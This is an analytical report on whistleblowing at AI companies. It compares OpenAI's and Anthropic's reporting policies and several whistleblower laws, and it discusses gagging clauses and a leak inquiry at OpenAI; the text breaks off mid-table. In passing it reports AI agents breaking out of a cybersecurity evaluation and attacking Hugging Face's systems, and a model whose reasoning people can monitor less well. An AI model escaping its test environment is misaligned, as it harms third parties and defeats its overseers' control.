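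The FAA gives up the chance to punish some careless people but learns about errors it would otherwise never have detected. An AI company could offer similar terms to an engineer who accidentally started an agent with weaker safeguards. Such a scheme would not protect Joan, because she typed her line on purpose. If she was warning customers, she would have to rely on whatever legal protection whistleblowers have.

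### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that this followed a public row about non-disclosure agreements that appeared to make staff ask permission before going to regulators, though OpenAI denied that this was ever their purpose. For *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asked developers about their policies that November, and at least two said they had one but kept it private. Anthropic published part of its own in December 2025.

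The table compares OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) with its replacement, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January.

| Need | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient outside the reporting line | HR, the legal team, or a web service called the Integrity Line | Compliance, which now runs the Integrity Line, as well as HR and Legal |
| Anonymity | Yes, and staff may not try to identify the person | Yes, and Compliance can hold a conversation without learning the name |
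| Deadline for an answer | None | For misconduct, a target of 2 working days to acknowledge and normally 30 days for an update; for AI safety concerns, none |
| Route to the board | Some categories of report go to the audit committee | Compliance may also send safety concerns to the board's safety committee |
| Route to a regulator | Any government agency | Any government agency or Congress, without telling OpenAI first |
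| Record of the decision | Feedback case by case | Compliance tracks each concern and says when its review is over, but does not promise written reasons |

The new version is clearly better, but its deadlines cover only misconduct, which it defines as breaches of law or policy and workplace hazards. If an engineer thinks a model is unsafe but nobody has broken a rule, her report counts as an "AI safety concern". OpenAI promises to tell her when the review of her concern has ended, but sets no deadline for it. Even 30 days would be too long for some problems, since Columbia's whole flight lasted 16 days.

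When OpenAI reviews a safety concern, Compliance asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and may conclude that they are. OpenAI does not treat this review as a formal investigation. It could easily become a way of telling staff that their bosses have already considered the matter. But somebody needed to ask the same question on 22 January 2003. An honest reviewer would have found that Ham's team was judging the value of photographs without knowing how good they could be. Under the 2024 policy, if someone objected to a product launch, OpenAI would have sent the objection to the team responsible for that subject, which might well be the team that had approved the launch.

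Two details would matter to people like Hale and Joan. OpenAI lists the unauthorised use of "alternative communication channels" as an example of misconduct, so a person who goes around a blocked channel may be reported herself. It also asks contract workers to go to their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency. If a labelling firm's worker finds a leaked key, the firm has a reason to keep quiet because it could lose the contract.

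Anthropic's policy is narrower. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by the campaign group AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), explains that the policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. Other kinds of wrongdoing were covered by policies that Anthropic had not published. An employee who noticed that the filters were off on the contractor platforms would first have had to work out whether that breached the scaling policy.

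Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. Reports about him go to the company's president. The recipient is therefore outside most people's reporting line. But both recipients are senior executives, and the officer responsible for the policy would naturally be slow to believe that the company is breaking it. AIWI's summary mentions no deadline for an answer.

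### Lawyers as recipients

Transformer criticised OpenAI's 2024 channels for running through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a complaint led to a lawsuit. A company lawyer's client is the company, so a lawyer who hears that a model failed a safety test has a duty to protect OpenAI from the consequences, which may or may not mean fixing the model. The company might also claim that the lawyer's notes are privileged, which would keep them from the employee if she later sued over retaliation.

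Lawyers know which threats against an employee would be illegal, and they can warn an angry manager before he makes one. They can do this without being part of the reporting channel, after someone else has received the report.

OpenAI's move to Compliance partly answers the criticism. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI counts 8 of its 13 recommendations as significantly or partly addressed, though OpenAI told AIWI that a revision was already under way. AIWI still objects that the policy does not show how independent Compliance is of Legal, HR and the executives. If the head of Compliance reports to the company's chief lawyer, little has changed. AIWI also found no way for staff to appeal the outcome and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders.

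### Whether to report internally first

OpenAI tells staff that they are free to go to the authorities, but strongly encourages them to use its own channels. It argues that this helps it understand problems early, and that judging a safety concern often takes a lot of context. According to Transformer, executives also fear that staff will release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. The argument about context is a good one, because a regulator who heard about the foam on 22 January would have needed days to understand it, while Ham could have approved the photographs that morning.

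The employee who objects bears the risk. AIWI cites two figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, which rewards people who report fraud. The person had gone to the employer first in 75% of successful cases in 2021, and in 95% of the retaliation cases the regulator documented.

If both figures applied to the same 100 whistleblowers and employers retaliated against 20 of them, 19 of the 75 who had gone to their employer first would have suffered retaliation (about 25%), compared with one of the other 25 (4%). The real figures describe different groups of people, so this sixfold difference is only a rough guide. Part of the difference arises because an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. Anonymity would therefore remove some of the danger of reporting internally, as long as the details of the report don't identify the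 person.

AIWI has also collected 6 named and 16 anonymous cases from AI and technology companies. It found that in most of them, people raised their concerns internally first and usually went outside the company only after that had failed. These cases can't show how often internal channels work, because a problem that a manager fixes rarely becomes a whistleblowing case.

Companies could publish the missing figures, such as how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous, and how many people suffered retaliation after reporting. Anthropic has committed to monitoring its system and having it reviewed, which AIWI calls a first among leading AI developers, but not to publishing the results. OpenAI promises neither in its policy. Published figures would still need careful interpretation, because a year without reports may mean that staff had nothing to report or that they were afraid to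 use the channel. Anthropic's empty list of flagged conversations was similarly misleading, because there had been no filters for eleven months.

Asking the staff would help to distinguish the two. AIWI says that many employees learn about their company's reporting system only when it is too late, but it gives no number. It has invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey, and plans to publish a report on the answers. The survey includes questions that only someone who works at these companies should be able to answer, to screen out impostors. Respondents will still be volunteers recruited by a campaign group, and those with a grievance are probably the most likely to take part. A company can put the same questions to its entire staff, including contractors, and compare the answers across teams.

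## Which disclosures the law protects

Joan's message to customers would get little protection in most places, even if she was right about the refund tool. Whistleblower laws protect people for giving certain information to certain recipients. They don't usually excuse whatever else a person did in the process, and Joan changed a live prompt without approval. In *Bolton School v Evans*, a teacher broke into his school's computer system to show that it was insecure. The school gave him a written warning, and he resigned. The English Court of Appeal held in 2006 that the school had punished him for the break-in and not for reporting the weakness, so the law did not protect him.

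The table shows whom each of five laws covers, what a report must concern, who may receive it, what someone like Joan must believe when she makes it, and what she can claim if her employer punishes her.

SB 53 is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The EU Whistleblower Directive requires each member country to pass its own law. Since 2 August 2026, the directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. The UK's Employment Rights Act 1996 covers nearly all kinds of work. AIR21 is a US aviation statute from 2000. The contractor law, section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code, covers companies that work for NASA or the Defense Department.

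| Law | Whom it covers | What the report must concern | Who may receive it | Belief required | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | AI developers' employees who handle the most serious risks | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the Act | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Reasonable cause | Lawsuit, court order against the employer, legal fees |
| EU Directive | Staff, contractors, suppliers' staff, applicants, former staff | A breach of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Employer or authorities; the public in limited cases | Reasonable grounds to think it true | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
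| UK Act | Workers, including agency staff | Crime, breach of a legal duty, danger to health or safety, and some other failures | Employer, lawyer, designated regulator; others on stricter conditions | Reasonable belief, with a higher bar outside the company | Tribunal claim, with no cap on compensation |
| AIR21 | Employees of airlines, aircraft makers and their suppliers | A breach of aviation safety rules | Employer or federal government | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
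| Contractor law | Employees of NASA's contractors and grant holders | Gross waste or mismanagement, a breach of law on a contract, or a substantial and specific danger | Congress, inspectors general, contract officials, law enforcement, courts, some managers | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |

### Who can use each law

SB 53 covers the fewest people. It protects only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone. An engineer who tests models for dangerous abilities would qualify, but a product engineer who came across the test results might not. The 50,000 contractors on Anthropic's feedback platforms would not qualify, because they weren't its employees. California's older, general whistleblower law would cover the product engineer, but only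 for reporting a breach of the law.

The EU Directive covers almost everyone who learns of a breach through work, including unsuccessful job applicants. It also protects colleagues who help them. It would presumably cover an evaluator based at an AI company too.

At NASA, protection depends on the person's employer. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers civil servants and protects most of their disclosures to anyone, including reporters, unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its release. Contractors' employees are protected only when they disclose to the recipients listed in the table. During Columbia's last flight, Rodney Rocha worked for NASA, while some of the other engineers worried about the foam strike worked for United Space Alliance, so they would have needed different legal advice about disclosing their concerns.

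All five laws protect people who make an honest and reasonable mistake. An engineer who reports that a safety control has failed is still protected if a second control turns out to have been working, provided the evidence she had supported her report. If she reports outside the company, British law also requires her to reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true. If she reports to someone other than a lawyer or the designated regulator, she must also not be acting for personal gain.

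The rules on proof matter as much as the remedies, because an employer rarely writes down that it fired someone for complaining. Under SB 53, AIR21 and the contractor law, the employee must first show that her report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway. The EU Directive goes further and requires someone to show only that she made a report and then suffered harm at work. The court then presumes retaliation until the employer proves otherwise.

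A valid claim can fail because it was filed too late. A contractor's employee has three years to complain to NASA's inspector general, but an aviation worker has only 90 days to complain to the Labor Department under AIR21. If the aviation worker spends four months trying to settle the matter with her manager, she loses her claim over the original punishment. AIR21 also excludes anyone who deliberately breaks a safety rule without the employer's direction, so it would not protect a mechanic who sabotaged a part to prove that inspectors would miss it.

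### When a danger breaks no law

Most private-sector whistleblower laws in America protect reports that somebody broke a rule. AI developers face few specific rules, so an engineer may discover something very dangerous that is legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) illustrates this with OpenAI's agents, which broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body, it is unclear whether any federal law would have stopped OpenAI from firing her, because she would have been describing a risk and could not have named a statute the company was breaking.

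The gap varies considerably between the five laws. The British Act protects reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, whether or not anybody has broken a rule. The contractor law protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". It covers companies with Defense Department contracts, and a related statute covers most other federal contractors. Some staff at AI companies that sell to the government may therefore have more protection than they realise, though an employer could argue that the danger must relate to the government contract.

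The EU Directive partly closes the gap by counting an act as a breach if it defeats the purpose of the rules, even when it is technically lawful. It is unclear how broadly a court would interpret this in a case involving an AI model.

SB 53 covers lawful dangers, but only those above its 50-casualty or billion-dollar threshold for catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues criticise this threshold, which would exclude a model that might kill ten people. SB 53 also protects reports that a company has broken the Act, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a company promises in its framework that a filter will always be on, an employee can report that it is off without showing that the danger meets the threshold. Employees can report less this way if the framework is vague.

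Courts have some experience with the phrase "substantial and specific", which American law has long applied to government employees. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told The Washington Post that a shortage of officers was making parks and parkways less safe. The government fired her in 2004. The appeals court that heard her case considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be, but did not require it to be catastrophic. She won her job back in 2011. By those criteria, a warning that a particular agent could reach the open internet during next week's test would have a good chance of being protected, while a vague fear that AI will end badly probably would not be.

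### The worry about trade secrets

If the law protects anyone who reasonably believes something is dangerous, a worried engineer might feel free to disclose a model's design, since almost any detail of a frontier model is relevant to some theory of how it could fail. She may also be mistaken. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish commentary, points out that criticising an employer doesn't make someone an impartial judge. They may misjudge the risk, lack context, or simply dislike a decision the company was entitled to make. The article rejects both silencing staff and turning every internal dispute into a leak.

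This is a serious objection to protecting public disclosures. It is much weaker against protecting disclosures to officials who must keep them confidential, and most of these laws protect little else. California also exempts reports that staff make under SB 53 from its public records law, so a rival can't obtain them by filing a request.

Existing law protects some reports that disclose trade secrets. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Under the EU Directive, a disclosure that meets its conditions is lawful even if it contains trade secrets, as long as the person reasonably believed the information was necessary to reveal the breach. An engineer who tells the EU's AI Office that a safety test failed would probably satisfy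 that requirement, but one who attaches the model's weights would not.

The American immunity, like the whistleblower laws, covers only reports of a suspected violation. Even if a new statute protected the job of someone who reports a lawful danger, she could still be sued over the secrets in her report. Congress could fix this by extending the immunity to confidential reports of danger, without allowing publication.

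### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main attempt to close the gap in federal law, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), was still a bill in December 2026. Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced it with senators from both parties on 15 May 2025, and the Senate sent it to the committee on health, education, labour and pensions. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups later wrote to the committee's chairman in support.

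The bill would protect people who report violations of federal law involving AI, failures to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, and security lapses that could let someone steal the technology. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a summary of the bill, says they could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double their lost pay. Accounts differ on whether the bill covers contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says it covers independent contractors, while Sayidali and colleagues describe that coverage as an improvement in a later version.

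In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote. Any one senator can block such a request, as CBS News explains in a report on another bill, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. The attempt evidently failed, because Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November, but it is unclear who objected or why. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that wider Senate talks on AI safety had also stalled and that the relevant committee would not act before the election.

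The bill's best chance is now probably the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered almost the same protections as an amendment to it. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) found that the House and Senate had still not agreed a joint text in mid-November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that they were still negotiating on 1 December, with most of the attention on chip exports to China. If the final text leaves out the amendment, the proposal will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Three of the bill's five original co-sponsors are Democrats, so the change of majority won't necessarily stop it from passing.

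Federal law could also displace California's. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a House proposal would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. One of its two authors has since been rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. It isn't clear how either version would affect SB 53's employment provisions. An organisation that writes SB 53 into its staff handbook should check the law again in the spring.

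### Contracts that keep staff quiet

An employee with a legal right to speak may have signed a document that appears to take it away. In 2024 OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, promising never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk. After the news site Vox exposed the terms that May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed by the provision, and the company backed down.

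In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former AI company employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* lists their four demands:

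- No agreements that stop staff from criticising the company over risks.
- An anonymous way to raise concerns with people outside it.
- A culture that tolerates open criticism.
- No retaliation against staff who speak up.

The signatories accepted that staff should not release trade secrets or other confidential information unnecessarily. They asked that staff be protected for publishing such information only after other processes had failed.

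SB 53 has since written parts of this into law for the few employees it covers. A developer may not enforce a contract that stops them from making a protected report. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, although OpenAI's published policy sets no deadline for safety concerns. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill protects an employee who criticises her company in public.

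Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had a similar dispute in autumn 2026. On 21 October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that her contract banned her from criticising the company for the rest of her life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior scientist who had also just left, posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He said it made no exception for protected disclosures, and that he had formally complained about it in September without result. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that current staff then checked their own contracts, and some found the same wording. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984".

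In response, a Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently changed its terms for new hires so that the clause no longer applies after they leave. New staff still can't disparage Google while they work there, and existing contracts did not change. According to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, current employees want Google to delete the clause from those contracts too.

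Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act already voids any part of an agreement between a worker and an employer that tries to prevent a protected disclosure, but it does not cancel the rest. Liguori objected to military contracts that Google is probably entitled to sign. Unless she was revealing a crime, a danger or some other failure on the Act's list, she was expressing an opinion, and the clause could still apply. A colleague who revealed that a model had failed a safety test would have a better case, but if she told a newspaper she would also have to meet the stricter conditions for going outside the company.

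An employee would therefore have to predict a tribunal's ruling before deciding whether to speak, and most people would stay silent. One DeepMind employee told The Washington Post that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people". Google may have copied it from an old template, but it would intimidate a cautious reader either way. Google's promise not to enforce the clause helps people who have left, and a court might hold the company to it, but they would have to go to court and argue for that. Deleting the clause would spare them this. Google could still protect its secrets, because a ban on criticism adds little to the protection a confidentiality clause already gives.

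### One fact told to three people

Suppose an engineer called Ruth discovers that the automatic shutdown for a dangerous system has not worked for three weeks. She tells her manager, who already knows and asks her to drop it. She then tells the same fact to a public authority, an outside evaluator and a reporter. Her employer changes in the table where necessary, so that every law can be tested on the same fact.

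| Law, and where Ruth works | Public authority | Outside evaluator | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, AI company | Yes, if her job covers such risks | No | No |
| EU Directive, AI company | Yes, if the fault breaches the AI Act | Only if the company chose it to receive reports | Only in limited cases |
| UK Act, AI company | Yes, if it is the designated regulator | Probably | Possibly |
| AIR21, aircraft maker | Yes, the Federal Aviation Administration | No | No |
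| Contractor law, NASA contractor | Yes, NASA's inspector general | No | No |
| Grassley's bill, AI company | Yes, if it becomes law | No | No |

An engineer who reports a danger to a public authority still has to choose the right one. SB 53 lists California's attorney general and federal authorities, but not the Office of Emergency Services, which she might contact because it receives the developers' own incident reports. If she did, she would have to rely on California's general law and show that she suspected a breach. Britain has no general AI regulator, so Ruth would need to find one responsible for the particular danger, such as the Health and Safety Executive for a risk to workers.

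The evaluator may understand the fault better than any official, but none of these laws names evaluators as recipients. British law comes closest to protecting a disclosure to one. Because Ruth has already told her employer, she can take the same information elsewhere if doing so is reasonable in all the circumstances. A tribunal considers whom she told, and telling a specialist who has promised confidentiality looks more reasonable than telling a newspaper. The Act also treats a disclosure as made to the employer if she followed a procedure that the employer authorised. Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which lets employees talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues, might count as such a procedure if it applied to British staff. A company in any country could settle the matter by stating in its policy that telling its evaluators is the same as telling the company.

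The EU sets the clearest conditions for when a reporter may go public. Ruth could do so if she had told an authority and it had taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in complicated cases. She could go public immediately if she had reasonable grounds to think that the danger to the public was imminent or obvious, or that the authority would probably do nothing, for instance because it was colluding with the company. A shutdown that has been broken for three weeks might count as an imminent danger, but she would be relying on a judge to agree afterwards.

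Telling all three on the same day is riskier than these rows suggest. The company can say that it dismissed Ruth for calling the reporter, which most of these laws don't protect, and not for reporting to the authority. In America it would have to prove this to a high standard, but a signed confidentiality agreement and a newspaper article would be useful evidence. If she tells the authority first and keeps a dated copy of her report, the company will find it harder to claim that it acted for another reason.

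### John Barnett's complaint against Boeing

Even someone who makes a protected disclosure may wait years for a remedy. John Barnett was a quality manager at the Boeing factory in South Carolina that builds the 787 airliner. He warned that sharp metal shavings were collecting near the wiring for the flight controls, and that defective parts had gone missing and might have ended up in aircraft. He said his managers responded by harassing him and blocking his attempts to move to other jobs. Boeing denied retaliating. In January 2017 he filed a complaint under AIR21, and he left the company that March.

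| Stage | What AIR21 provides | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Finding by the Labor Department's investigators | 60 days | About four years, and they dismissed the complaint |
| Hearing before a judge, if either side objects | As quickly as possible | Due in June 2024 |
| Final order | 120 days after the hearing ends | None before Barnett's death |

Barnett died on 9 March 2024 while he was in Charleston giving evidence to lawyers for the case. The police concluded that he had killed himself. He had filed more than seven years earlier, and no judge had yet decided whether Boeing had punished him. His family sued the company for wrongful death in March 2025 and settled later that year.

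The authorities dealt with the defects much faster than with the man who had reported them. In 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration confirmed part of his report, found that at least 53 defective parts were missing, and ordered Boeing to correct the problems. By then AIR21 had served the public reasonably well, because the information had reached an agency that could act on it.

One case can't show how long these complaints usually take, and the investigators did find against him. But AIR21 gave him no way to take his delayed complaint to court. Under the contractor law, an employee who has waited 210 days without a decision can take the claim to a federal court and ask for a jury. In Britain, a tribunal can order that a dismissed whistleblower's pay continue until the full hearing if she applies within seven days and looks likely to win. SB 53 lets an employee ask a judge for a temporary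 order against the developer while the case continues. Few people would think to do any of this in the week they lose their job, so it is better to see a lawyer before making the report.

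## Investigating a suspected bypass

If the shop dismisses Joan and she sues, the court will ask what she did and why the shop acted. Most of the evidence on both points will come from the shop's investigation. If the shop rushed the investigation, it may be unable to show that it had a fair reason, even if it had one.

An investigation has six steps. The organisation limits the harm, preserves the records, establishes what the person accessed or disclosed, checks what permission they had, hears their account, and has someone with no stake in the result decide the case. Some of these steps overlap, but the decision has to come last.

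### How each step goes wrong

On Saturday morning the shop discovers Joan's line telling customers that the refund tool is faulty. It can limit the harm by sending refunds to a queue for human staff, which is safe whether or not the tool is faulty. Restoring the last approved prompt is riskier, because if the tool really has been charging people when it should pay them, the charges will start again. The shop should also suspend Joan's permission to edit prompts, but leave the rest of her access alone unless it has a reason to remove it. Otherwise she will lose the emails she needs to defend herself, and her colleagues will assume she is guilty.

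An engineer who repairs the refund tool on Saturday may unintentionally destroy the only proof that it was broken on Friday. The shop therefore copies the tool, the log and the relevant emails before anyone fixes anything. Investigators can easily save the suspect's messages but forget her manager's, which would show whether he told her to leave the fault alone.

The third step is simple in Joan's case, because the shop can count the customers who saw her message and check whether it was true. A leak to a newspaper is harder, since the information may have reached the newspaper by several routes. The investigator should list everyone, inside or outside the company, who knew each detail in the article, rather than start with a suspect, because almost anything a suspect did that month can look relevant.

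Whether someone had permission depends on the rule in force at the time and on how staff understood it. If five other engineers had changed prompts at night without anyone objecting, the organisation needs to explain why it is punishing only Joan. Spoken permission counts too, although the person who gave it may be reluctant to admit it.

An employee suspected of a bypass should get the allegation in writing before anyone decides the case, with the date of the incident and the rule allegedly broken, so that they can respond to it. The hearing should also stick to what the employee did. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, recalls interviewers questioning him at length about his views on safety and his team's loyalty.

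Witnesses need a way to speak in confidence, because few people will criticise a chief executive under their own name when he may soon be back in charge. An inquiry into the conduct of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ended with his return to the board in March 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information.

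Joan's manager can't make the decision, because he would be judging his own instruction. The investigator shouldn't make it either, since someone who has spent three weeks building a case will find it hard to doubt. A small firm may have to ask an outside lawyer to decide. Whoever decides should read the evidence, including Joan's answer, and not just the investigator's summary.

### The leak inquiry at OpenAI

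The best-documented recent case is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR when METR examined the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Balesni worked on commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. Wang was a programme manager who had publicly supported slowing AI development.

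On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that Astra passes information from later layers of the network back to earlier ones, which lets it calculate more before it writes anything.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the article "confused" and said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But OpenAI's published test report on Astra describes a substantial decrease in how well people can monitor its reasoning. The company has therefore disclosed the effect, even if it wanted to keep details of the technique secret.

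Within weeks of the article, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI's security investigators called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

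Greenblatt had two connections to OpenAI's staff. As chief scientist of Redwood Research, he had drafted a proposal that summer for AI companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki, and later helped write a similar proposal. METR had also contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the logs of the Hugging Face attack, so Korbak's job involved dealing with him.

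The security officers saw on the phones that some researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI called all three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. The Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October, but the exact date of the meetings isn't public.

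### What the two sides say

OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. After they published a four-page letter on 8 October, the company replied that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It also said that it is extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints the reply.

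*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* adds that the company said all three dismissed employees broke its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

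The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company and that OpenAI gave them no written explanation of what they had mishandled. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their claim to have acted "within the working norms of the time". They say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

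Wang says OpenAI gave her only one reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year earlier. IT didn't remove it, she couldn't do so herself, and her phone's mail app mixed the executive's messages with her own. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September, told the executive within minutes, asked IT again to remove her access, and shared the contents with nobody. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company did object to.

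| Question | Agreed | Disputed | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with Greenblatt | He was in touch with Korbak and Balesni, partly on Signal | Whether they went beyond what OpenAI allowed | The terms of the permission Balesni describes |
| The leak to The Information | OpenAI opened an inquiry after the article appeared | Whether the three or Greenblatt had any part in it, which they deny | The source |
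| The mailbox | Wang had access to it | Whether her use of it was misconduct or a mistake | How many messages she opened, and how IT handled her requests |
| The dismissals | OpenAI accused all three of mishandling sensitive information | Whether this was the real reason | The rules, the information and the dates |

Korbak's statements differ a little. On 8 October he wrote that OpenAI had blamed the way he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done or when. He later told the Journal that the company had mentioned "unsanctioned channels", and he and Balesni both say its leaders cited the disappearing messages. He therefore knew roughly what OpenAI objected to, but may not have known which message or information it meant.

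### Searching a personal phone

OpenAI had an understandable reason to ask for the phones. Only the people in a Signal chat can read it, and no copy passes through the employer's systems. If someone had used Signal to send Greenblatt a design, the phones might have held the only evidence.

An employee under suspicion can hardly refuse a request to unlock her phone, because refusing looks like guilt. The phone will also hold messages to her family and her doctor, and perhaps to a lawyer or a regulator. If a security officer comes across a protected disclosure and the company dismisses the employee the following week, the company will find it much harder to show that the disclosure played no part in the dismissal. The law on what an employer may demand varies from place to place, so the company needs legal advice before it asks for access.

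The investigator can keep the request narrow by writing down whose chat he wants to see and for which dates. The employee can then keep hold of the phone and open only that chat, with a lawyer or colleague beside her, and both sides can sign a note of what they saw. If the investigator needs a copy, an outside specialist can make one and hand over only the relevant messages. OpenAI's request for the chats with Greenblatt sounds reasonably narrow, but it isn't publicly known what else the officers looked at or whether the three felt able to refuse.

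How strongly disappearing messages suggest a leak depends on how many innocent people use them. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a researcher leaked, and that 95% of leakers would use disappearing messages. Finding them would raise the chance to about 12% if 80% of innocent researchers also use them, and to about 51% if 10% do. Korbak says using them is basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. OpenAI could check this by asking its other researchers whether they use them and promising not to punish them for their answers.

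It also matters when the deletion setting was on and in which chats. Deleting messages in every chat is probably a habit, but switching deletion on for one contact just after hearing about the inquiry is more suspicious. The investigator can't compare her chats without searching more of the phone.

An employer can reasonably ban disappearing messages for this sort of work even if nobody has leaked anything. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that California's attorney general opened an investigation in September into the Hugging Face attack, subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, and sued it on 16 November. Korbak's messages to a man who was analysing the attack could have been relevant evidence. There is no public sign that OpenAI gave this as a reason. Its spokeswoman said only that Signal wasn't approved and that using it wasn't the sole reason for the dismissals.

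### Evidence of a sound inquiry or a pretext

OpenAI's inquiry is hard to assess against the six steps because most of the public detail comes from the people the company dismissed. The company evidently saw no emergency, since in the week he left Balesni was still asking colleagues why OpenAI was negotiating with outside auditors over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. The investigators may have been taking their time over the evidence, but OpenAI also dismissed him while he was criticising it on a matter of some importance to its leaders.

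The hearing looks like the weakest step. Investigators questioned the three, who had a chance to explain their contacts with Greenblatt, but all three say they never received a written allegation. thezvi observes that OpenAI didn't say in its reply whether it had told them about the additional breach of trust. If it hadn't, the procedure was at fault even if the charge was true, because they had no chance to answer what may have been the most serious charge.

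It is also unclear who made the decision. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. Korbak had been arguing internally for METR to get more access, and METR's report had embarrassed OpenAI a month earlier. Any executive involved in either matter had a stake in the result.

A few facts would help to settle whether the inquiry was sound, and OpenAI probably has all of them.

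| Fact | Would suggest a sound inquiry | Would suggest a pretext |
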